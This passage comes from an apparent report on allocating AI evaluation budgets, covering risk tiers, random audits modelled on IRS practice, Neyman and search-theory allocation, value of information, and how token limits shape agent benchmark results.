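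The other weakness of the staged procedure is that it can wrongly clear a dangerous model. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities, while the procedure begins with simple ones. These simple methods are compatible with the Code only if the first test is easier than the real task, so that a model that fails the test would also fail in an attacker's hands. HonestCyberEval is designed to meet this condition. A plain set of prompts may not meet it, because a model can do badly for lack of a suitable scaffold, as o3 did on software repairs. If the first test wrongly clears 5% of dangerous models and five of the 50 are dangerous, the chance of missing at least one is 23%.

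### Where tiers go wrong

Training compute is a convenient basis for risk tiers because developers can report it before anyone runs a test, but it is only a rough guide to ability. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The o3 model had the same training whichever scaffold it used, so a threshold on training compute would put strong and weak o3 agents in the same tier. It could also miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous with good tools or long runs.

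A declared purpose can be just as misleading. In the ARC examples, a knowledge assistant is in the middle tier, but one that remembers users between sessions and handles regulated data belongs in the top tier. An inventory would list both as tools for answering questions. Users also put systems to uses that nobody declared. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, and argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment. They want auditors to keep checking systems in use and to estimate the risk that each is breaking its safety or fairness requirements.

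Any rule that makes one tier less demanding than another gives people a reason to aim for the less demanding one. The US agencies that dropped the high-impact label from some systems around the compliance deadline had this incentive, whether or not each change was justified. A developer can keep a model's training compute just below a threshold, or tune the model to a known test. Vadlamani and colleagues point to Volkswagen's emissions scandal and to a dispute in the 1990s over Sun Microsystems' results on CaffeineMark, a speed test for software.

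A secret test is harder to game, but developers can't plan for it and outsiders can't check that officials apply it consistently. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that, under the American framework, officials keep the detailed benchmarks classified but publish a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

Errors are hardest to notice in the lowest tier. If a department tests only its top tier, it will find faults only there, and its records will seem to confirm that it sorted the systems correctly.

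### Random checks in every tier

Tax authorities have the same difficulty. Auditing the most suspicious returns brings in the most money, but it doesn't show how much tax goes unpaid overall or whether the authority suspects the right people. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore audits about 15,000 returns a year chosen at random within groups, in addition to those with high risk scores. It uses the results of the random audits to estimate unpaid tax and to build the risk score.

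Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of tax audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate the total unpaid. Using random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were all known, they simulated an agency that could audit only 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year. The agency chose returns at random for two years, then by one of several methods. The researchers repeated each simulation on 20 different samples of the data.

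| How the agency chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in estimated average | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest amounts, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random draw weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

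Adding a small share of randomly chosen audits to the targeted ones cut the bias, which is how far the estimates are from the truth on average, from 16.4% to 6.1%. It also reduced the money found by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error.

Henderson and colleagues developed the weighted draw. A model predicts how much each audit would recover, and the program groups similar returns. It then draws groups with a probability that rises with the predicted amount, and picks a return at random within each group drawn. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the program can correct for the uneven draw by dividing each audit result by that return's chance of selection. For example, a return with a 2% chance counts as 50 returns.

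The researchers prefer this method because it guarantees an unbiased estimate, which is a priority for the IRS, but the estimate has a large spread. Combining bias and spread into a typical error (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 31% for the weighted draw, 19% for targeting alone and 10% for targeting with some random audits. A department that has no legal need for an unbiased estimate might reasonably choose targeting with some random audits.

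The same correction works for tiers. Suppose a department has 20 systems in the top tier, 39 in the middle and 100 in the lowest, and tests all 20, a random 13 of the 39 and a random 10 of the 100. It finds serious faults in six top-tier systems, two middle-tier systems and one low-tier system. Each middle-tier result represents three systems and each low-tier result represents ten, so the estimated total is 6 + (2 × 3) + (1 × 10) = 22 faulty systems, although the tests found only nine. Almost half of that estimate comes from a single low-tier system, so the department has reason to test more of that tier. The next section covers how to divide the money between tiers.

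The main difference from tax auditing is that the numbers are small. If ten of the 100 low-tier systems have serious faults, ten random checks will miss all of them a third of the time. Twenty checks reduce that to about 10%, but at the appointment agent's price they would cost nearly $1.2 million. Starting each check with a cheap test lowers the cost of the sample.

The comparison with tax audits fails in other ways too. Auditors measure results in dollars, and one missed return costs the treasury little. A single missed AI system could do more damage than all the others together, so random checks can't replace thorough testing of the systems with the worst possible outcomes. An auditor can also learn most of what there is to know about a return by reading it line by line, while an evaluation can easily miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. On the other hand, taxpayers make their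 mistakes separately, but many AI systems share a model, so a fault found in a random check of one Copilot tool could also exist in dozens of others.

Drug regulation offers another way to avoid neglecting low-risk sites. A 2012 law requires the US Food and Drug Administration to schedule factory inspections by risk. The agency must consider each factory's compliance record, its recalls, the danger of the drugs it makes and whether it has been inspected in the past four years. Under a similar rule, an AI system would move up the list the longer it went without a test. No system would go untested forever, but owners could predict roughly when their turn would come, which they can't do with a random draw.

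Drug inspectors also have a legal right to enter factories, and they have detailed manufacturing rules to check the factories against. A company or government department can give itself similar access to the systems it runs. Government institutes and outside evaluators depend on developers' permission, so they mostly can't select unreleased models at random.

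## Dividing the budget between systems

Tiers and random checks narrow down which systems to test, but the tester still has to decide how many runs each one gets. Suppose a department has 1,011 systems: one agent that can make payments, ten assistants that patients consult, and 1,000 small tools for jobs such as sorting email. A run costs $20 on any of them. The department should give each system about the same number of runs if it wants to know how well they work on average, but nearly all the runs to the agent and the assistants if it wants to find the faults that would do the most damage.

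### Estimating an average

For each system, let *w* be its weight in the average (its share of all users, for example), σ the spread of its results from one run to the next, *c* the cost of a run and *n* the number of runs. The variance of the weighted average, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = Σ w²σ² / n

where Σ means the sum over all systems. The total cost, Σ c × n, can't exceed the budget. An extra run on a system lowers the variance by about w²σ²/n² and costs *c*. If a dollar lowered the variance more on one system than on another, the department could improve the estimate by moving money to it. At the best allocation, w²σ²/(n²c) is therefore the same for every system, which gives

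n ∝ wσ / √c

This is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, adjusted for the cost of each run. If a run costs 100 times as much on one of two otherwise similar systems, that system gets a tenth as many runs but ten times as much money.

Differences in spread usually matter less. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so it falls only from 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.3 at 90%. If half the systems pass 50% of items and half pass 90%, Neyman allocation gives a variance only 6% lower than giving every system the same number of runs. If the better half pass 99%, the reduction is 31%.

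Published tests have found gains of a similar size. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used the rule to choose which benchmark questions to have experts label. They had a smaller model answer every question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and used the same answers to estimate the spread in each group. With 70 labelled questions, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random selection, and on average the method needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. Because the larger model might struggle where the smaller one was consistent, they added a constant to each estimated spread and took at least one question from every group.

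The right split also depends on which error the tester wants to reduce. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive the split for several goals, for AI graders with different prices. To minimise the sum of the scores' squared errors, the number of runs should be proportional to σ/√c, as above with equal weights. To minimise the largest error, it should be proportional to σ², regardless of the cost per run. A department that owes every system's owner a usable score should prefer the second split.

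Because the spreads are unknown before testing starts, Lee and colleagues begin with a fixed number of trial runs for every combination of answer and grader. They then add a margin to each estimated spread so that a combination still gets enough further runs if its first few results are similar. A tester who does no trial runs can divide the budget by size alone. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which compares ways to audit AI outputs, finds that this gives the strongest guarantee among its fixed designs.

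Suppose all 1,011 systems in the example have equal weights and spreads. A budget of $127,000 buys 6,350 runs, or about six per system. Even if the pass rates are near 50%, the standard error of the overall average is 0.6 percentage points. But if the payment agent has a fault that shows up once in 100 runs, six runs have a 6% chance of revealing it.

### Finding a fault

To find faults, the department needs three other quantities for each system: *L*, the loss it would avert by finding the fault; π, the chance that the fault exists; and *q*, the chance that a single run reveals it if it does. The chance that *n* runs all miss an existing fault is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the department should maximise

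Σ L × π × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

After *n* runs without a failure, the plan's next run has an expected value of Lπq(1 − q)ⁿ, so each run is worth slightly less than the one before. Suppose the department stops when a dollar of testing averts less than λ dollars of expected loss. Setting the value of the next run equal to λc and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(Lπq / λc) / −ln(1 − q)

rounded up to a whole run. A system for which Lπq is below λc gets nothing, because even its first run is a poor use of money. With ample money λ is 1, and with a limited budget the department raises λ until the total fits.

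Suppose π is 0.1 and *q* is 0.01 for every system, and *L* is $100 million for the agent, $5 million for each assistant and $20,000 for each tool. The first run on a system then averts an expected loss of $100,000 for the agent, $5,000 for an assistant and $20 for a tool. For a tool, this equals the cost of the run.

| | Detection rule, $127,000 | Detection rule, half the money | Averaging rule, $127,000 |
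|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 848 runs | 560 runs | about 6 runs |
| Each of 10 assistants | 550 runs | 261 runs | about 6 runs |
| Each of 1,000 tools | 0 runs | 0 runs | about 6 runs |
| Expected loss averted | $14.98 million | $14.60 million | $1.04 million |

The agent has 20 times as much at stake as an assistant but gets only about 1.5 times as many runs. Each doubling of *L* adds 69 runs, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the stakes.

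Halving the budget removes about 288 runs from each of the eleven tested systems, whatever its stakes. It saves $63,500 and raises the expected loss by about $377,000. At the smaller budget λ is about 18, so one more dollar of testing would avert about $18 of expected loss. The head of the department could cite that figure when asking for more money.

The mathematics comes from the Second World War, when US Navy researchers hunting submarines had to divide limited search time over a large area of sea. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, proves that when detection follows this kind of formula, the best plan spreads additional effort evenly over the area already searched. The equal loss of 288 runs is the same result applied to a reduction in effort. Such a plan also remains the best one if someone cuts the budget halfway through. For the department, that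 means giving the first 298 runs to the agent and then rotating through all eleven systems.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested a related idea on scenarios for a single AI agent. They recorded 824 runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, each with an impact score from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. They then replayed the recordings to see what a tester with fewer runs would have found. Their best method multiplied each impact score by an estimated chance of failure, which it updated after every run. With 50 runs, it found 86% of the maximum possible impact from failures, compared with 25% for testing the scenarios in rotation. A simpler method, which mostly chose the scenario with the highest impact times observed failure rate, reached 82%.

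Rotation spent about a third of its runs on the 24 scenarios that never failed. Its disadvantage shrank as the budget grew, and with 700 runs it found 81% of the possible impact.

These percentages include repeats of the same failure. A tester could therefore raise the total by rerunning a scenario already known to fail, even though the detection rule gives no value to such a rerun. The experiment supports concentrating runs where impact and the chance of failure are high, but it doesn't show that 50 runs would find 86% of the distinct faults.

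### What a result can change

The detection rule assumes that finding a fault averts the loss, but someone still has to fix the system, restrict it or switch it off. The *value of information* from a test is the expected outcome when the department decides after seeing the result, minus the expected outcome when it decides without it.

Suppose one of the assistants would bring $2 million in benefits but has a 10% chance of an unrepairable fault that would cost $5 million. Without a test, the department would release it and expect to gain $2 million − (0.1 × $5 million) = $1.5 million. A perfect test would let the department withhold the assistant in the 10% of cases with the fault, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million. The test is therefore worth up to $300,000. *L* in the detection rule should be $3 million here, which is the $5 million cost avoided by withholding a faulty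 assistant minus the $2 million in benefits given up.

The test would be worth nothing if the benefits were $6 million, because the department would release the assistant even if it knew about the fault. It would also be worth nothing if a law or contract obliged the department to keep the assistant running unchanged. But a test can be valuable when the department would otherwise withhold the assistant. If the benefits were only $400,000, the department wouldn't release the assistant untested, and a perfect test would be worth $360,000 because the assistant would usually pass and be released.

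In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) extend this argument to repairs. They prove that evaluation has no value if engineers can't repair anything, if the repair schedule is fixed in advance, or if engineers can repair everything at no cost, because they would then do so whatever the results. If they can repair only one of two weaknesses, an evaluation that identifies the worse one is worth the difference between them. A manager therefore needs to know the repair budget to set the evaluation budget sensibly.

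Zhang and Esposito study an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in roughly fortnightly batches, but the firm changed the live agent's behaviour only three times. Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. In June, while engineers worked on how the agent reconnects dropped calls, the reviewers' scores for a test version fell sharply, but the decline never reached the live agent. The engineers reversed one of the changes, but no record shows whether the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own tests prompted them to do so.

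*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying, before building an evaluation, which decisions will depend on it. Those decisions can be small. *From More to Better* (2026) notes that a test of one debugging task can help developers fix a coding agent without determining whether they release it.

When a buyer is choosing between systems, more runs are useful only if they could change the choice. If an agent is clearly behind after a few tasks, it doesn't need further testing, even if its exact score is still uncertain. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) sets up this problem for software agents. The tester spends 1% to 25% of the cost of a full comparison, then picks the agent with the highest estimated accuracy among those whose running costs stay under a cap. In one calculation about assigning models to jobs, *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) estimates that better information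 about the models' quality is worth roughly $35,000. But *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) warns that redoing every task with the person alone and with the AI alone can cost more than the evaluation is worth.

Testing also competes for money with other ways to reduce harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calculates expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the severity of the harm. A budget is well divided when the last dollar spent on validating the model prevents as much loss as the last dollar spent on controls around it. In a highly automated system, most failures reach the outside world, so controls should get a larger share. For the payment agent, having a person approve large payments might prevent more loss than several hundred extra test runs.

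### Fixed costs

Both allocation rules so far count only the cost of runs, but the appointment agent's test cost $54,000 to build before the first run. At that price, no tool in the example is worth a test of its own, because the expected loss from a fault in any one tool is $2,000.

With $127,000, the department can build two such tests and have $19,000 left for 950 runs. If it tests the agent and one assistant, the best split is 624 runs on the agent and 326 on the assistant, and the expected loss averted is $10.5 million. If the ten assistants are similar enough to share one test, the department can cover all eleven systems with 357 runs on the agent and 59 on each assistant. This raises the expected loss averted by about $1.5 million, to $12.0 million.

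Both plans leave large losses that more testing could avert. Building a separate test for each of the eleven systems and running each one the full number of times would cost $721,000 and avert $14.98 million in losses. The detection formula isn't enough to choose between such plans, because it compares single runs, and the fixed cost of building a test doesn't pay for any runs. The department has to work out the best split for each set of systems it might test, then compare the totals.

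Fixed costs change the averaging rule too. Suppose that testing a tool on an existing test still costs $1,600 for setup, as it did for the appointment agent. Testing all 1,000 tools would cost $1.6 million before any runs, so it makes sense to test a random sample. If *F* is the fixed cost per system, *s* the spread between runs on one system and *b* the spread between the systems' true pass rates, the best number of runs on each sampled system is

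n = (s / b) × √(F / c)

With *s* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = $20, the formula gives about 36 runs per tool. The $127,000 then covers 54 tools and estimates their average pass rate with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If setup were free, the best allocation would be one run on each of as many tools as possible.

*DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a study of audits of AI-written programs for computer-aided design, finds that deeper audits can make conclusions less reliable under a fixed budget, because they leave money for fewer tasks and fewer attempts. No single depth was best in every setting, and optimising depth and coverage together didn't consistently beat a well-chosen fixed depth.

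The same trade-off applies over time. Zhang and Esposito model each round of tests as a fixed cost plus a cost per recording. When sampling error is small, the best interval between rounds is proportional to the square root of a round's cost, so if rounds cost four times as much, they should happen half as often. The best interval is shorter when the agent changes faster or its failures cost more. Zhang and Esposito couldn't calculate it for micro1 because they didn't know what a round or a failure cost the firm.

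### When the inputs are guesses

The random checks in the previous section are one source for π. They found serious faults in 30% of the tested systems in the top tier and 10% of those in the lowest. *L* usually comes from judgement, and *q* is the hardest to know because nobody has seen the fault yet.

Errors in *L* and π matter little for a system well above the cut-off. Overestimating the agent's *L* tenfold adds only 229 runs, or less than $5,000. Near the cut-off, they can be serious. Suppose one of the small tools has access to patient records, so that a fault would cost $2 million instead of $20,000. The tool should get 459 runs, but the department gives it none and so never discovers the mistake.

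An error in *q* matters for every system. If the agent's fault appears once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 100, the planned 848 runs have only a 57% chance of revealing it, and the best number of runs is about 6,200. A department that is unsure of *q* should therefore try to raise it before buying more runs, for example by writing tasks that put the system under the conditions most likely to trigger the fault.

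*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) shows that a search plan can be optimal according to the searcher's beliefs and still have a lower true chance of success than another plan. This risk is smaller in long searches, because the true chance of success approaches certainty as the effort grows. With a small budget, success depends much more on the searcher's initial guesses.

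Hong also considers searchers who disagree. They usually pool their beliefs and make one plan, but making a plan from each set of beliefs and combining the plans sometimes works better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $2 million fault in a tool at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first expert's plan would give the tool 459 runs and the second's would give it none, for an average of about 230. Pooling their estimates first would give it 391. Neither method is always better, but a large gap between the results shows that the allocation depends on a disagreement the experts could investigate before allocating the runs.

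### When systems share faults

The detection rule adds up losses as if each system had its own fault. If all 1,000 tools run on one model and the fault is in that model, they share one fault with a combined loss of $20 million. The rule then assigns the tools 688 runs in total, although it assigned none when it treated them separately. A department that applies the rule to one product at a time can therefore miss a shared risk that is too small to notice in any single product.

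For the assistants, sharing a model reduces the number of runs needed. If the same fault exists in all ten or in none, the department needs about 780 runs in total instead of 5,500, because a failure in any one of them reveals the fault in all ten. Since most real systems can also have faults of their own, it makes sense to test the shared model once and keep some runs for the parts that differ.

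Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge a similar weakness in their method. It records failures separately for each scenario, although scenarios governed by the same company policy probably fail for the same reasons.

### Harms without a price, and minimum floors

Some harms are hard to express in dollars, such as a death, a wrongful denial of benefits or help with a biological weapon. Scores have the same problem, because they also set how much one harm counts relative to another. On Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's scale, a failed irreversible action counts exactly five times as much as a failed lookup. Mougan and colleagues argue that no single measure can capture even how informative an evaluation is. Their advice to keep testing until the evaluators are confident fits the precautionary principle in EU law.

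The department could instead set a target for detection, without first putting a price on the harm. A 95% chance of detecting a fault that appears once in 100 runs requires 298 runs, which cost $5,960. The department can then calculate the price of harm that this target implies. If there is a 10% chance that the fault exists, 298 runs is the best number when the fault would cost about $400,000. If the fault could kill someone, most people would consider that figure far too low and ask for more runs.

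A price also tends to favour large groups, since a fault that affects few people usually adds up to a smaller loss. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculates what protecting a small group would take in a simulated audit with a maximum failure rate of 5%. An audit of 400 cases would pass a system 85% of the time even if the system failed 15% of the cases from a group that made up 1% of its use. Certifying the system for that group would take 312 of the group's own cases, or 31,200 cases in total if the auditor draws them at random from all users. Access to records that let the auditor select the group's cases directly can therefore help more than a larger budget.

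These problems are the main argument for a *floor*, a minimum amount of testing that every system or group gets whatever the formula recommends. deVadoss cites earlier work showing that if an audit can't reach some share of a system's use, the worst-case regret is at least half that share, however precise the audit is elsewhere. Regret here means the extra failures compared with the best decision the department could have made with full knowledge. If 20% of a system's use goes untested, the audit results would be the same whether the system always fails there or never does. Whatever the department decides, its regret will be at least 10 percentage points in one of those cases.

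Floors also affect the people who build and run the systems, because an owner who knows that a product is below the cut-off has no reason to expect a test. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models an inspector who may lack the capacity to audit. Each missed audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector can't act, which weakens deterrence even if the inspector is willing. A completed audit can interrupt this process even if it finds nothing wrong. The model also treats a missed audit and a clean audit as different evidence, and this distinction is lost if an inventory lists both as "no known faults".

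Setting a minimum number of runs for every system can be expensive. Ten runs on each of the 1,000 tools would cost $200,000, more than the department's budget, and would have only a 10% chance of revealing any given fault. Running a very cheap automated test on every tool and full tests on a random few would cost less.

When the budget is large, reserving part of it for this does little harm to the evaluation of the most important systems, because the last runs on those systems add little. If the department sets aside 10% of the $127,000, the agent and the assistants each get about 58 fewer runs, and the expected loss from their faults rises by about $17,000. If the budget were half as large, setting aside 10% would raise the expected loss by about $134,000.

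## Setting the compute limit for each agent task

The calculations so far have treated the price of a run as fixed, but the price of running an agent depends partly on the token budget the tester sets. An agent works until it finishes, gives up or exhausts that budget. Quadrupling the budget can make a run cost up to four times as much, but it may also let the agent complete tasks it would otherwise have failed.

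### Why the score is a curve

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens each, and records how many tokens it had used when it solved each one. A task that took 8 million tokens would have been a success under a limit of 10 million and a failure under a limit of 5 million. The records therefore give the score for every limit up to 50 million:

score at limit t = runs that succeed within t tokens / all runs

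The score can only rise or stay level as t increases. A published score is one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising there, the agent can score higher at a larger t.

A tester who reads the whole curve from one set of long runs assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a shorter limit. METR points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. If the scaffold tells the agent its limit, the tester may need separate runs at each limit.

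Low limits affect long tasks first, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how the tokens needed grow with a task's length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, for 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

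Under the fitted power law, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens, a limit of 2.5 million would rule out success on every task longer than about 2.5 to 3.7 hours, while the agent could still finish shorter ones. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, which imply a steeper rise than the power law.

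Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates two reasons an agent might use more compute. One is that larger tasks take more work, as they do for people. The other is that an agent can put more compute into a task of the same size, for example by trying again or checking its answer, with eventually diminishing returns. If the compute limit is too low for even the basic work, testers learn almost nothing about the agent's ability.

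The minimum compute limit falls as models improve. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's narrow cyber tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

### What higher limits revealed

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's main experiment, which tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with up to 100 tasks each. Every model made ten attempts at every task with the same simple scaffold. When a run's history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. It received feedback on whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and only a neutral acknowledgement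 in the other half.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
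| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The usual limits for the two software benchmarks are the upper ends of estimated ranges. They were already high enough to achieve most of the gains. The average for FrontierMath is less certain than the others because the experiment used only 12 of its problems.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI argues that this is because compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the scaffold or the automated grader could also have caused the plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points if they received feedback on whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points if they didn't. A tester should give such feedback only if the people who might use or misuse the system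 would have it too. Unlike a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, a patient can't easily tell whether medical advice is right.

The study also includes earlier AISI results from two cyber tests. In the first, ten models attempted 71 narrow tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. Agents solved about 8% of these tasks only after more than 10 million tokens. These long runs averaged about $10 each, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

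AISI summarises results on the narrow tasks as an 80% *time horizon*, which is METR's measure of the task length at which a model reaches a given success rate, here 80% instead of 50%. Increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the most advanced models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is rough and probably extrapolates beyond any task the agents attempted, since the longest task in the set in May took 12 hours.

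The limit also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI still uses the lower limit to track trends, because it makes results comparable over time and because without it the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. But a government that relied only on the lower-limit results would underestimate both the current level of ability and its growth. If the budget allows long runs, a tester can report results at both limits from the same records.

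### How a small budget can hide a dangerous ability

A tester without the budget for long runs might leave out the longest tasks instead. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how this affects an evaluation meant to give early warning of a dangerous ability.

In the simulation, the 50% time horizon of AI systems doubles roughly every seven months, following METR's trend. Testers evaluate a new system every three months from 2025 to 2030. Bova estimates from METR's data that the cost of running a task doubles when the time a human needs to complete it doubles. A full evaluation covers tasks the system passes between 10% and 90% of the time. When money is short, testers drop the hardest tasks first.

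If the tasks are spread evenly over doublings of length, and the tester has a fraction f of the full budget, Bova's cost formula simplifies to

longest affordable task = f × longest task + (1 − f) × shortest task

If the full evaluation covers tasks of 1 to 256 hours, half the budget is enough for tasks of up to 128.5 hours, because the last doubling, from 128 to 256 hours, uses about as much of the budget as all the earlier ones combined. A tenth is enough for tasks of up to 26.5 hours.

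Bova then compares two ways of deciding whether a system has crossed a danger threshold, which is set at tasks that take a person 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. One is a weighted score, in which harder tasks count for more. An invented example with five levels of difficulty shows how it can fail. The success rates are those of an agent that has just become dangerous:

| Level | Weight | Success rate | Contribution to score |
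|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 94% | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 80% | 2.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **8.26** |

The testers therefore set the alarm threshold at 8.26. If their budget doesn't cover level 5, the same agent scores 7.26, and agents have to improve by about half a level before one triggers the alarm. If tasks at each level take four times as long as those at the level below, half a level is one doubling of ability, which takes seven months at the rate Bova assumes. If the testers also drop level 4, even a perfect agent scores only 6, so no agent can trigger the alarm.

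The other method fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − h)))

Here x is the logarithm of the task's length, h is the point at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. In the example, the rates at the first three levels are enough to put h close to level 4, even if nobody runs the harder tasks. In Bova's simulations, the weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With a smaller budget, it detected the ability late or not at all, while the logistic curve did not lag.

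The comparison favours the logistic curve, because Bova generated the success rates from a curve of the same shape. A real agent might instead do well up to some length and then fail abruptly.

A logistic curve also doesn't correct for a low token limit. Bova's testers leave out the hardest tasks, so those tasks don't count as failures, whereas a tester with a low limit keeps them in and records a failure whenever the agent runs out of tokens. AISI fitted logistic curves for both of its estimates and still got 2 hours with the lower limit and 14 with the higher one.

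It is better to treat a run that hits the limit as unfinished. Statisticians call this result *censored*, because the tester knows only that success would have taken more than the limit. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) adapts methods from survival analysis, which handles censored results, to predict how many steps or tokens an agent will need when the tester doesn't have the budget to let every run finish.

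### Many short runs or a few long ones

A budget of one billion tokens allows 400 runs of 2.5 million tokens or 20 runs of 50 million, if every run uses its full limit. With a different task for each run and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for the 400 short runs and 11 for the 20 long ones. The short runs give a more precise estimate, but only of what the agent can do with 2.5 million tokens. That may be what a buyer comparing two coding assistants wants to know, but a government worried about well-funded hackers needs the long runs to measure what the agent can do with more tokens.

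The tester can spend 50 million tokens on a single task in one long run or in 20 short runs of 2.5 million tokens each. If each short run has a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds. But if the task takes 10 million tokens, all 20 will fail. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale. Repeating runs that stop below that range achieves almost nothing.

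McFadyen and colleagues used their recorded runs to compare one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. For HealthBench, which awards partial scores, success meant scoring above the median.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
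| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

On the three benchmarks where agents use tools over many steps, splitting the budget into separate attempts helped only near the maximum budget, and only slightly. Newer models benefited less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. HealthBench scores levelled off early as runs grew longer but gained the most from separate attempts, although in practice someone would have to recognise the best of the ten answers.

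Independent attempts also work better on self-contained problems. Dong and Shigida (2026) found that they solved more of 216 competitive programming problems than an agent working in steps did for the same money. This held across models and levels of difficulty.

Even on longer work, starting again eventually becomes better than carrying on. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of having the better solution. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best adds exactly 400 points, because the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger set. By the largest budgets, continuing a single session added less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens for all four systems, so new sessions were a better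 use of the tokens.

### Raising the limit in stages

The limit can vary by task. Suppose a tester has 100 tasks and runs each once. With a limit of 50 million tokens per task, the runs could use up to 5 billion. The tester could instead start with a limit of 2.5 million, which allows at most 250 million tokens in all, and rerun only the failures at 50 million. If the agent solves 60 tasks in the first round, the 40 reruns use at most 2 billion tokens, for a total of at most 2.25 billion.

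The staged plan has the lower maximum whenever

share of tasks solved at the low limit > low limit / high limit

which is 5% in this case.

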